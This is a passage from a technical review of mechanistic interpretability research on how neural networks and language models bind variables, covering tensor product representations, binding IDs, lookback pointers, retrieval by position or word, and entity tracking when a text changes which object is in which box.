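When the edit matched the sentence, it worked at least 94% of the time. It worked 7% of the time or less in twelve of the sixteen mismatched combinations, and between 38% and 61% of the time in the other four, which all involved relative clauses. The edits' success therefore depends on grammatical structure, but in sentences with relative clauses it also appears to depend partly on word position or something closely related to it.

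### Pairs that the formula has never seen

A network that gives every pairing its own unrelated vector could pass both the replacement and editing tests. Edits would work perfectly, because anyone who knows those vectors can subtract one and add another. The formula can also fit such a network if its role and filler vectors are long enough, because W can then map each pair to an arbitrary vector. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by building an encoder that uses a random vector for each letter-position pair and showing that DISCOVER fitted it well.

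If the vectors are unrelated, though, the vector for one pair gives no information about the vector for another. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, they might leave out every list with C in third place but keep lists with C elsewhere and lists with other letters in third place. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the formula fitted to the remaining lists can predict the vector for C in third place. The formula succeeded on such pairs for an encoder designed to use tensor products and failed completely for the encoder with random vectors.

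The baseline for the results on trained networks is a generous estimate of what lucky guessing could achieve. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose the data used to fit the formula never had A, C or D in these positions. Even without systematic binding, the formula might place M, Q and W correctly and assign the other three letters to the remaining positions at random. There are 3! = 6 possible assignments, so the chance of getting the whole list right is 1/6. With n unseen letter-position pairs, the chance is 1/n!. With one unseen pair the chance is 1, so only lists with at least two are informative.

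Most of the trained networks clearly beat this baseline when there were several unseen pairs. The transformer that took letters alternately from the two ends of the list did not, and neither did the first layer of some language models. GPT-OSS beat the baseline in five of the six tasks, but not in arithmetic. On the validation examples with two unseen pairs, the formula scored 43% in arithmetic, below the baseline of 50%, and between 94% and 100% in the other tasks. McCoy and colleagues point out that noise could cause such a failure even in a network with systematic binding. But performance also fell most in arithmetic when they replaced GPT-OSS's vectors, so the case for tensor product structure is weakest for that task.

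The successes often depended on a penalty that makes the formula use fewer dimensions. In three language models, accuracy on validation examples with five unseen pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. This dependence isn't a serious problem, because the penalty favours an economical formula over one with arbitrary codes when both fit the data. If the network's vectors for different pairs were unrelated, the economical formula's predictions would still be wrong.

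McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs from the formula, but the networks had trained on the full range of lists and sentences. DISCOVER therefore gives good evidence that role and filler are separable in the codes for familiar pairs, but it does not show that a network can bind a filler to a role in which it has never seen that filler. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. They suggest that a network may develop regular codes only for the combinations it has encountered. They compare this to a table of word vectors in which king − man + woman ≈ queen. If "queen" had never occurred in training, the table would have no useful vector for it, however regular the others were.

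### Probes and analogies from the same formula

If the formula describes a network's vectors well, it should also predict what other methods find in them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) tested this on recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers, and on six larger models that read sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Three of these were language models and three were embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

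They show that a linear probe for a role, such as the object of a sentence, can be derived from the formula without training the probe. First, subtract b from the network's vector and multiply the result by an approximate inverse of W to recover the sum of tensor products. Next, multiply this sum by the unbinding vector for the object role to get a filler. Finally, take the dot product of that filler with the vector for every known word and pick the word with the highest result. Every step before the final choice is linear, so these steps combine into a single matrix and a constant, as in any linear probe.

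In the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, both these constructed probes and ordinary trained ones identified the subject, verb and object correctly more than 99% of the time. In ModernBERT, another embedding model, the constructed probe for subjects was right 90% of the time and the trained one 99%. The two kinds of probe also tended to fail in the same places. For example, in one type of recurrent network that reversed lists, the trained probe identified the first number 59% of the time and the constructed probe 57%, while both always identified the last.

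That network still reversed every list correctly, and its decoder reversed 99.96% of lists correctly when given the formula's vectors. The decoder evidently extracts the first number nonlinearly. A network's vectors can therefore fit the formula without allowing the clean linear unbinding that makes tensor products attractive, because W may map the pairs too close together.

Additive analogies follow from the formula even more directly. For the lists 2 1 7, 3 1 0 and 3 5 0, subtracting the second list's vector from the first's and adding the third's should give the vector for 2 5 7, because the terms for the 3 and the 0 cancel and the 5 replaces the 1. In the recurrent networks, the vector nearest to the result was the right one 99.2% of the time. Zhang and McCoy could also skip the second and third lists and compute the change from the formula, with equal or better results. In the same way,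 they derive sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a few active features, and interventions that copy an activation from one run to another.

These derivations unify the methods, but they add less independent evidence than you might expect from their number. If a formula approximates a network's vectors well, calculations using the formula should give roughly the same results as calculations using the vectors. The analogies would also work if every pair had its own unrelated vector, since the cancellation requires only addition. In the three language models, the formula accounted for 64% to 74% of the variation in the full-stop vectors, leaving a substantial part unexplained.

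Zhang and McCoy provide better evidence by testing unseen pairs. They withheld seven nouns from the subject position and seven others from the object position. On sentences containing those pairs, the formula explained 95% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors, compared with 97% on sentences without them. For number lists with at least one unseen pair, the recurrent decoders averaged 94% accuracy.

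### Squares and colours on a game board

Board games offer an unusually clear set of roles. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer that other researchers had trained on 20 million Othello games. It learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. Earlier work had found that linear probes could read the state of each square from its activations, using 192 separate directions, one for each combination of the 64 squares with three states (empty, occupied by the player about to move, or occupied by the opponent).

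Lee and colleagues replaced these directions with a tensor product probe. It has one vector for each square, which serves as a role, and one for each state, which serves as a filler. A further set of learned numbers turns the model's activations into a matrix B, and the score for state c on square s is

score(s, c) = r_s · B f_c

The probe matched the 99% accuracy of the linear probes with 58% as many parameters. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes to the same size with a standard method that makes no use of squares and states, accuracy fell to 85%. They also used the probe to edit the board inside the model, by replacing the state of a square in B and translating the change back into the model's activations. The model's predicted moves then matched the legal moves for the edited board almost exactly.

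Neither result favours tensor products over separate vectors for each pair of square and state. Edits based on the ordinary linear probes worked equally well. Lee and colleagues also trained another tensor product probe on artificial data in which each combination of square and state had its own random vector, and it too reached 99% accuracy. High accuracy with shared square and state vectors can therefore come from the probe rather than from the model.

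OthelloGPT did differ from the random codes in how its square vectors were arranged. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, against 24% for the random codes. The arrangement of the vectors thus reflects the layout of the board. But these results describe how the squares resemble each other, and are weak evidence about how the model attaches a state to a square. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT represents the board as a tensor product.

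McCoy and colleagues are similarly cautious about how networks produce the vectors they describe. They compare their work to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow. A standard transformer has no step that takes the tensor product of a role and a filler. Their method also cannot distinguish full tensor products from the compressed versions in the major vector symbolic architectures, because the matrix W can do the compressing. To find out how a model attaches a particular filler to a particular role, researchers need to trace the information from token to token as the model processes its input.

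## How language models link entities to their attributes in a text

To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", a language model has to link "pie" in the question to "Ann" in the text. Most research on how it does so builds on a proposal by Feng and Steinhardt that the model tags each pair as it reads. It gives one tag to the vectors at "Ann" and "pie" and another to the vectors at "Pete" and "jam". When a question mentions pie, the model looks for the name with the matching tag. These tags, called binding IDs, carry no information about people or food, so the model can use the same ones in a text about shapes and colours.

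### Exchanging the tags

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked Meta's LLaMA-30b where one of them lives. If their proposal is right, the country and its tag are the only information in the activations at "France" that affects the answer.

To test this, they ran the model on a second text with different people and countries, and copied the activations at one of its countries into the same place in the first text. If Italy replaced France, for example, the model answered as if Alice lived in Rome and still placed Bob in Bangkok. They call this property factorizability. The copied activations came from a text that never mentioned Alice, so they can't have contained the fact that she lives in Italy. Something common to both texts must have connected her to the new country, such as a tag for the first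 person-country pair.

The countries were also in the same positions in both texts, which could explain the result equally well. LLaMA models use token positions only when attention compares queries with keys, so researchers can change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two names, or of the two countries, the model kept the original pairs, a property called position independence. Moving a country later in the text did make it slightly more likely as an answer, but this happened whichever person the question was about.

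The simplest way to attach a tag to a word is to add two vectors:

activation at a country = country vector + ID vector

activation at a name = name vector + ID vector

The ID vectors for names and countries can differ, as long as the model treats the right ones as a match. It is hard to isolate an ID vector, but the difference between two of them is easy to estimate. Averaging over 500 texts removes the particular countries and leaves the difference between the ID vectors for the first and second pairs. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their tags, so that the model pairs each person with the wrong country. The table gives the model's accuracy, judged by what the text actually said:

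| ID vectors exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The recovery in the last row is the best evidence for tags. If the added vectors had just damaged the model's record of the text, changing both sides would have done more damage than changing one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

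Addition works here because a transformer has a separate vector at each token, so each sum needs to hold only one word and one tag. If the model added everything into one vector, it would lose the pairs as well as the word order. "Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie" would give the same total as the original text, because it contains the same words and tags. When one vector must hold several pairs, as at the full stops that McCoy and colleagues studied, the model needs something more like a tensor product. Adding a tag also leaves the word's own vector unchanged within the sum, which comes closer than a tensor product does to the strict separability that Holyoak and Hummel require.

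The same ID vectors work in different kinds of text. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the ID information, which reduced accuracy to 0.30, about chance. Restoring it with ID vectors from the same task raised accuracy to 0.88, and using vectors from texts about who likes which fruit raised it to 0.80. Vectors from texts that list all the names before all the countries gave an accuracy of 0.87, so the IDs do more than mark words in the same sentence. Exchanging IDs worked more reliably in larger models. The experiments show that binding IDs work for new pairings of familiar words, but they did not test new words.

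Feng and Steinhardt also found a task that a model solved differently. They gave Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, a list of labelled options followed by a film review to classify. One list labelled "Negative" C and "Positive" A, and another swapped the labels. Copying the activations at the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it from one text to the other was almost enough to reverse the model's labels. If those activations had contained only the word and a tag for "first option", the copy would have changed nothing, since both were the same in the two texts. The model must have stored the label itself with the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

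### Order of mention

In all these texts the first name goes with the first country, so a binding ID might only record the order of the pairs. The position test doesn't rule this out, because it moved the tokens only after the model had computed their vectors. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) tested this idea with texts that place seven objects in seven boxes. One text begins with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H.

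Dai and colleagues took the model's activations at the box named in the question and looked for the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction arranged the boxes by order of mention, regardless of their letters. When they pushed the activation for Box Z along this direction in equal steps, the model's answer changed from coffee to stone, map, map again, string, watch and meat. This is the order of the objects in the text, except that the third step should have given "coat". They explain the error by noting that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay inside one range or jump over the next.

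This fits Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that the model could distinguish two pairs using new ID vectors, made by mixing the real ones, only if the new vectors were far enough from each other. When they were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%. Order of mention therefore seems to form a continuous scale, on which neighbouring pairs in a long list might be hard to tell apart.

### Pointers and addresses

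To use a tag, the model must be able to get from the question to the word that carries it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism for this, called a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as "first character", to two places. One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds the information to be retrieved, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token where the model may need the payload. The pointer helps form an attention query and the address helps form a key. Because they match, attention brings the payload to the later token.

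A lookback is useful when the question comes after the text. The model can't compute every possible answer in advance, but it can store addresses alongside information that might be useful later.

Prakash and colleagues studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. They propose that the model answers using two lookbacks. The first uses the order of the characters and objects to identify the relevant drink as the second one. The second uses that result as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

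To test the second of these steps, they ran the model on another story that introduced Carla and her cup first and gave her tea. They then copied the activation at the last token of this prompt into the original run. When they copied it at layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea", so by then the activation contained the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". That is the wrong answer to both questions, but beer is the first drink in the original story, just as Carla's tea is the first drink in the other. The copied activation must therefore have contained "first drink" rather than the name of a particular drink. The effect was consistent across 80 story pairs, and is unusually direct evidence that a model stores a pointer separately from the value it points to.

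### Three ways to find the answer

In positional retrieval, the model finds an answer by its place in the order of pairs in the text. Early evidence for this method came mainly from texts with two or three pairs, and it was weaker in texts with seven. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also use two other methods on longer lists. In lexical retrieval, the model uses the word in the question, such as "Ann", to find what the text pairs with it. In reflexive retrieval, the model first gets a pointer to the answer word itself, then uses that pointer to find the word in the text.

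All three normally give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of texts like these:

| | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Source | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the activation at the last token from the source run into the original run, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. If the activation contains "second pair", the model should answer "jam", because Joe's jam comes second in the original text. If it contains "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If it contains nothing relevant, the answer should remain "tea".

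The model might also answer "pie" because the copied activation already contains the finished answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source text so that Ann loves cod, which the original text never mentions. Copying the activation at the same layer did not produce "cod", as expected if the activation is a pointer, because the original text has no "cod" to point to. Copying it one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, did produce "cod".

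Reflexive retrieval explains how a model can answer "Who loves pie?" when it can't rely on order. In "Ann loves pie", the vector at "Ann" can't contain anything about pie, which comes later, so a search for a name marked with "pie" would fail. But the vector at "pie" can contain a pointer to "Ann". The model copies this pointer from the earlier "pie" to the "pie" in the question, and then to the last token, where it uses the pointer to find the name. In Gemma 2 2B, blocking attention from the question's word to its earlier occurrence and the token just after that occurrence, in layers 8 to 12 alone, reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later in the text than the word used in the question, as with "What does Ann love?", blocking attention from the question's word to every listed item at every layer still left accuracy at 90%.

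In lists of 20 groups, positional retrieval controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour for groups in the middle. Most other answers matched lexical or reflexive retrieval, or were items close to the position indicated by the copied activation. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and in two of those models on all ten tasks that Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed.

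They summarise the mixture in a formula for how strongly the model favours the item in group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval select. Each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. If σ is half a group, the groups next to p get 14% as much positional support as p itself. If σ is two groups, they get 88%, so position barely separates them from p, and an exact lexical or reflexive signal can determine the choice.

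On one task in Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. Exact positional retrieval alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. These scores come from runs in which the copied activation made the three methods give different answers. When the researchers made positional retrieval give the same answer as one of the other two methods, the model consistently gave that answer.

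*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the positional test on lists of ten groups and searched automatically for the prompts where it worked. The search found the same pattern as the earlier study, with position explaining retrieval well for the first three groups and the last, but not for the fourth to ninth. The two studies share an author and a model, so the second checks the result more than it independently confirms it.

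As Gur-Arieh and colleagues added more filler sentences between the groups, lexical retrieval weakened and positional information about early groups became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

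### Separating the signals inside attention

The score that an attention head gives to a query and a key doesn't show whether they matched by order, by word or by something else. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found a way to separate these contributions. To isolate order, they multiplied query vectors by key vectors, averaged the products over cases where the order matched, and subtracted the average for cases where it didn't:

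ΔC = average(q ⊗ k when the order matches) − average(q ⊗ k when it differs)

Contributions that are equal in both cases cancel out. The main directions of the resulting matrix show which parts of the queries and keys encode order. They isolated the lexical signal similarly, by changing the word in the question.

In texts that put nine objects in nine boxes, the order signal usually took up two or three dimensions in the relevant attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, and the word identity signal took up nine or ten. Lee and colleagues then swapped these signals in the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping either signal moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had a negligible effect. The order signal also worked for objects they had not asked about when isolating it, as a general tag should. Some of the attention scores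 remained unexplained, so the heads probably use other information as well.

### When the contents change

In most stories, some things move. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then someone swaps the contents of R and S. The model can't change the vectors it has already computed at "rabbit" and "sock". It could write a new record of what every box contains after the swap, or it could keep the old record and account for the swap when it is asked a question.

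Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found evidence that four Gemma and Llama models work out the effect of a swap when they answer a question, rather than writing a new record after the swap. If a text puts a sock in Box S, swaps the contents of Boxes R and S, and then asks about Box R, the model uses the swap sentence to get from R to S and retrieves the sock from where the text first mentioned it. If the model had written a new record after the swap, copying activations from the full stop of the swap sentence should have changed its answers about all three boxes. The copy had a limited effect, mainly on the box in the original question. Copying activations from just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes.

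Oh and Demberg traced this process to a small part of the network. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of heads determines which position in the text the model attends to. Oh and Demberg took a text where the answer was the first object and copied only this group's attention proportions into the model's run on the original text. The model's score for "rabbit", the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. When the other text differed only in its objects, the score for the new object rose by 0.26. These heads therefore pass on the object's location but very little information about the object itself.

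Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, reached a similar conclusion about texts that describe objects being put into, removed from and moved between boxes. They trained probes on the last token before the answer in CodeLlama 13B. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box the question asked about were nearly 90% accurate, against about 50% by chance. Probes that predicted where every mentioned object was stayed below 30%, against about 12% by chance. The model seems to gather information about a box only when a question requires it.

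The model handles removal especially crudely. When the text says "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model marks the jar as removed, which makes "jar" a less likely answer for every box. Deleting this mark at the word "jar" restored "jar" as an answer. Probes could also read the correct combination of jar and Box 2 from the vector at the box number, but deleting that information there didn't change the answer, so the model doesn't seem to use it.

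This finding predicts particular mistakes. If Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, removing the one in Box 0 should not affect Box 3. CodeLlama 13B left the pill out of Box 3 in 56% of such cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 27%. When the text removed an object from one box and then put it into another, CodeLlama omitted it 62% of the time and Llama 1% of the time. Deleting the mark at a single layer restored the missing pill in nearly three quarters of the two-pill cases that went wrong. The standard test did not reveal this weakness because it never used two objects with the same name.

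*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) provides weaker evidence that models keep no running record.

The texts in that study gave two objects different colours, and probes at one object's token could read that object's colours only slightly better than the other's. This advantage faded within about 16 sentences of filler, although the models could still answer questions about the colours. The models probably retrieve the colours from the original mention each time.

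### Differences between models

Model families share a general method of retrieval but differ in the details. Oh and Demberg changed the binding IDs in the queries and keys of the heads that direct the model's attention. In Gemma 2 9B, changing either side redirected attention to the wrong object, and changing both in the same way largely cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads match query IDs against key IDs. In the two Llama models, changing the keys had a large effect and changing the queries had little, so changing both did not cancel the effect. The larger Gemma model showed the same pattern as Gemma 2 9B, but only weakly.

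Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found greater variety among three models with about a billion active parameters each. One of four tasks was to remember which person lives in which city. Xu grouped attention heads by what they attend to, disabled each group and measured the loss of accuracy. No two of the twelve combinations of model and task depended mainly on the same type of head to a similar degree, so two models can bind names to cities through different circuits. In one of the models, OLMoE, the most important heads for this task were those that attend to the previous token.

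Newer models may also bind in ways that these studies have not covered. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes models that keep separate, nearly perpendicular representations of the current entity and the previous one, but can use the second for only some purposes. It also reports that later models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeed at a task that this limitation makes difficult, which suggests that they have either overcome it or found another method. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of such models, so nearly all the detailed evidence comes from smaller or older models with public weights.

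### How this differs from a computer's memory

A language model stores each value at the token where it appeared, together with information about its order and the words it belongs with, and retrieves the value later. This is closer to an associative memory, with order and words as keys, than to the way a computer program stores variables. A program keeps a variable's value at an address, where assigning a new value replaces the old one and reading the variable returns whatever is there.

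Language models still bind variables in an important sense. They can pair familiar words in arbitrary ways, researchers can change one pair without disturbing another, and a model can hold a pointer such as "second drink" without the drink itself. But the binding is temporary and depends on a search, so it fails in different ways from a computer's memory. A model's representations of the middle positions in a long list overlap, so a failed search often returns a neighbouring item, whereas neighbouring addresses in a computer are as distinct as distant ones. The removal mark that Tang and colleagues found also suppresses an object in every box, while a computer can delete a value from one memory cell without affecting identical values elsewhere.

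A computer overwrites a variable's old value, but a language model may return an outdated one when a text changes the variable repeatedly. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested models on texts that assign new values to the same variable many times. Of the 333 errors in one experiment, 331 were earlier values of the right variable, and none was a value that the text had never mentioned. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters still made mistakes after 64 updates, but the models answered every question correctly on texts of the same length, 320 lines, that never changed a value. More recent frontier models made the same kind of error when the updates became more complex.

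Writing out intermediate steps can help. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because it divides a long series of changes into shorter stretches of text, over which the model's marks fade less.

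## A small transformer that learned to follow variable assignments

The studies discussed so far examined language models after training, so they show how the models bind names to values but not how the models learned to do so. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on a task that consists almost entirely of variable binding, and examined it at many points during training.

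### Sixteen assignments and a question

Each program in the task has 17 lines. The first 16 give a variable either a digit or the value of an earlier variable, and the last line asks for the value of one variable. A shortened program might be:

```
b = 8
d = 3
q = b
k = q
z = q
f = d
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because z takes its value from q, q takes its value from b, and b is 8. This chain has three steps, and the chains in the programs have between one and four. The remaining lines are distractors. The line k = q branches off the chain, and d = 3 and f = d form a separate one.

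In early experiments with simpler programs, models learned to answer without following the assignments. Wu and colleagues therefore made their generator favour long chains, so that a program usually contains several. The probability that a new line extends a chain is proportional to the cube of the chain's length, so a chain of three assignments is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. They also balanced the data so that questions with one, two, three and four steps were equally common.

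The model has 37.8 million parameters in 12 layers, with eight attention heads per layer, and treats every character as a token. Wu and colleagues trained it on 450,000 programs, going through them 15 times, and tested it on 49,000 others.

### From guessing to following the chain

In the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit. It was right about 12% of the time, little better than picking one of the ten digits at random.

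Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there for thousands of steps. The model was now mostly answering with the digit on line 1, or sometimes the one on line 2. Line 1 always contains a digit because there is no earlier variable to refer to, and that digit is often the answer because long chains tend to start early. The model got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2.

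After about 14,000 training steps, accuracy began to rise again and eventually passed 99.9%, regardless of how many assignments the model had to follow or where the answer was. Five more training runs from different random starting weights went through the same three phases.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, suggest why models learn such dependencies late. The training signal that would make an attention head attend more to a token is proportional to the attention the token already receives. If a competing token's score is higher by 5, the right token gets about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the attention, so the head learns to use it very slowly. In their small transformers, trained on simple code, the competing tokens were symbols such as "=" and ";". Blocking the training signal from these symbols made the models learn to use variables sooner. Adding noise to the signal from variables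 delayed this learning, but noise would do that under almost any theory. Attention to line 1 might have similarly slowed learning in Wu and colleagues' model, though neither study tested this.

### Following the 8 through the layers

Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to find the value's route. They made a copy of each program with a different digit at the start of the chain, say 5 instead of 8, and moved activations from the copy's run into the original run, one token and layer at a time. If the answer changed to 5, the value was passing through that token and layer.

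In a program containing b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value moves along the right-hand sides of the assignments and then to the question. The table shows the attention heads that mainly carry it, where 6.5 means head 5 in layer 6:

| Where the value arrives | Heads that bring it there |
|---|---|
| "8" in b = 8 | None, since it is part of the input |
| "b" in q = b | 6.5 and, less strongly, 7.7 |
| "q" in z = q, then "z" in the question | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
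| The colon, where the model answers | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and the third move, which suggests that the model reuses a learned operation at different points in a chain.

The trace is incomplete for four-step programs, which have the longest chains. Changing the activations at any single token after the second one in the chain had no effect on the answer. The model still answered these programs correctly, so the value may reach the question by several routes, and changing only one of them may not be enough to change the answer.

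### The residual stream as addressable memory

Attention has to select b = 8 from all the earlier lines before it can copy the 8 to the "b" in q = b. Wu and colleagues propose that the model does this by using the residual stream as an addressable memory, like a computer's. Each memory location is the vector at the right-hand side of an assignment, its address is the variable name on the left, and its content is the digit. The vector at "8" in b = 8 would hold both "b" and 8, so attention from a later "b" could locate it by name and copy the digit.

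To test this, the researchers looked for the parts of these vectors that encode digits and the parts that encode names. They first converted each vector of 512 numbers into 256 components, then trained two classifiers that selected the most useful ones, 10 for the digit and 26 for the variable's name. Swapping only the digit components between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name components did so 87% of the time.

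A variable and its value are therefore separable in a stronger sense than in a tensor product, because they occupy different directions in the same vector and one can change without the other. The scheme resembles the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models, with the variable's name as the ID. But each program queries only one variable, so the exchanges do not show whether the other variables kept their values.

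Zhao and Du looked for a similar code for variable names in Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger language model. They ran it on 1,000 random programs, took the activations at layer 20 wherever a program referred to a variable, and selected the 30 dimensions that best predicted which variable it was. In a plot of these dimensions, each of the 26 variables formed its own cluster. This is much weaker evidence than the exchanges, because the input at each of those tokens was the variable's name, and selecting dimensions that predict names makes clusters likely. The plot shows that the activations still contain the name at layer 20, but not that the model uses the name as an address.

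Wu and colleagues also trained probes to read the values of all the variables from the vector at the end of each line. The best probe was right for only 31% of the variables that had a value. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model saves effort by tracking only the assignments that matter for the question, but attention reaches only backwards, so the question cannot affect the vectors on the lines before it. If the 8 reaches q = b when the question is about z, it also does so when the question is about f. The model must therefore work out values on lines that turn out to be irrelevant. The probes probably failed because the values are spread over the lines rather than all held in one vector. The models that Oh and Demberg studied, by contrast, work out the effect of a swap only when they answer.

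### The shortcut that remained

The trained model still uses the digit on line 1. When that digit is the answer to a question with two or more steps, it reaches the colon by layer 1, long before it could have travelled along the chain. When the answer is elsewhere, later layers override the line 1 digit.

The shortcut probably survived training because removing it would hardly have reduced the model's errors. It gives the right answer whenever the answer is on line 1, and other heads eventually learned to correct it in the remaining cases.

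The shortcut caused errors when Wu and colleagues varied the length of the programs from 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The model evidently doesn't switch to following the chain when the shortcut fails.

The failure probably occurs because the shortcut finds line 1 by its distance from the colon. The digit on line 1 is 64 tokens before the colon in every training program, but 80 tokens before it in a program with 20 assignments. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, found a similar contrast between two tasks. One required a model to jump back a given number of places, and the other to find an earlier pair of letters that began with a given letter. A model trained on the letter task stayed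 above 90% accuracy on inputs 53 times as long as those in training, while one trained on the number task failed on inputs only slightly longer. They prove that in an idealised head that looks a fixed distance back through n tokens, the gap between the two highest attention scores is at most 2π²/n², so doubling the length cuts this limit to a quarter. The limit does not apply to a head that matches symbols and ignores position.

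A general rule for these programs is to follow the assignments until you reach a digit. The model learned something close to this rule for answers on lines 2 to 16, with a special case for line 1. The main test did not reveal the special case because all its programs were the same length as the training programs.

### Chains of up to 13 steps

Wu and colleagues also tested the model on chains longer than the four steps it had trained on. When the answer was not on line 1 or 2, accuracy stayed high for chains of up to 13 steps. When it was on one of those lines, accuracy fell as chains grew longer.

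This is good evidence that the model did not just memorise procedures for one to four steps, but the route in the table can't explain it. If the value moves one line at a time, a 13-step chain needs at least 13 moves, but the model has only 12 layers, and each can move the value only once. The model could take larger steps if lines also copied references. For example, the line z = q could first copy the reference to b from q = b, and then attend directly to the line that assigns b. If every line did this in every layer, the distance covered would double each time, and four layers could handle 16 steps. Urrutia and colleagues report that their models sometimes learned to take more than one step per layer. The long chains may also be easier than they look, because a 13-step chain in a program with 16 assignments leaves only three other lines that could supply a wrong digit.

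Pretrained language models show some sign of working step by step. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on chains of family relations, such as a son's sister. The models generally used more layers to combine the information as the chains got longer.

### What the weights store

The activations must hold the variables' current values, as they must hold any pairing that first appears in the input. The weights store a procedure for marking each value with its variable's name, looking for a matching name and copying the value found there.

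In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found the matching step in the weights of an even smaller transformer, which has two layers with one attention head each. Its inputs assign numbers to some of 12 variables and end with a sum to compute. For example, the answer to "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19" is 36. Sums are modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it and receives a copy of its name. The token where the model answers receives copies of the names in the sum. In the second layer, this token looks for numbers marked with the same names. The part of the attention score that compares variable u with variable v is

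score(u, v) = (V e_u) · M (V e_v)

where e is the vector for a variable's name, V is the first layer's matrix for copying names, and M combines the second layer's query and key matrices. All of these are weights. Exoo and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of variables and found that it was highest when u and v were the same. The values of the variables do not appear in the formula.

The feed-forward part of the second layer then adds the two numbers. The vector it receives for b + 4 when b is 3 is almost the same as the one for 3 + 4, so the same component adds in both cases. The model first learned to add plain numbers, and later training connected variables to that component. Exoo and colleagues had withheld about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers from training, in every form, and had kept certain variables out of one of the two positions in a sum. The model got 99.4% of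 sums right with the withheld pairs and 99.6% with variables in new positions.

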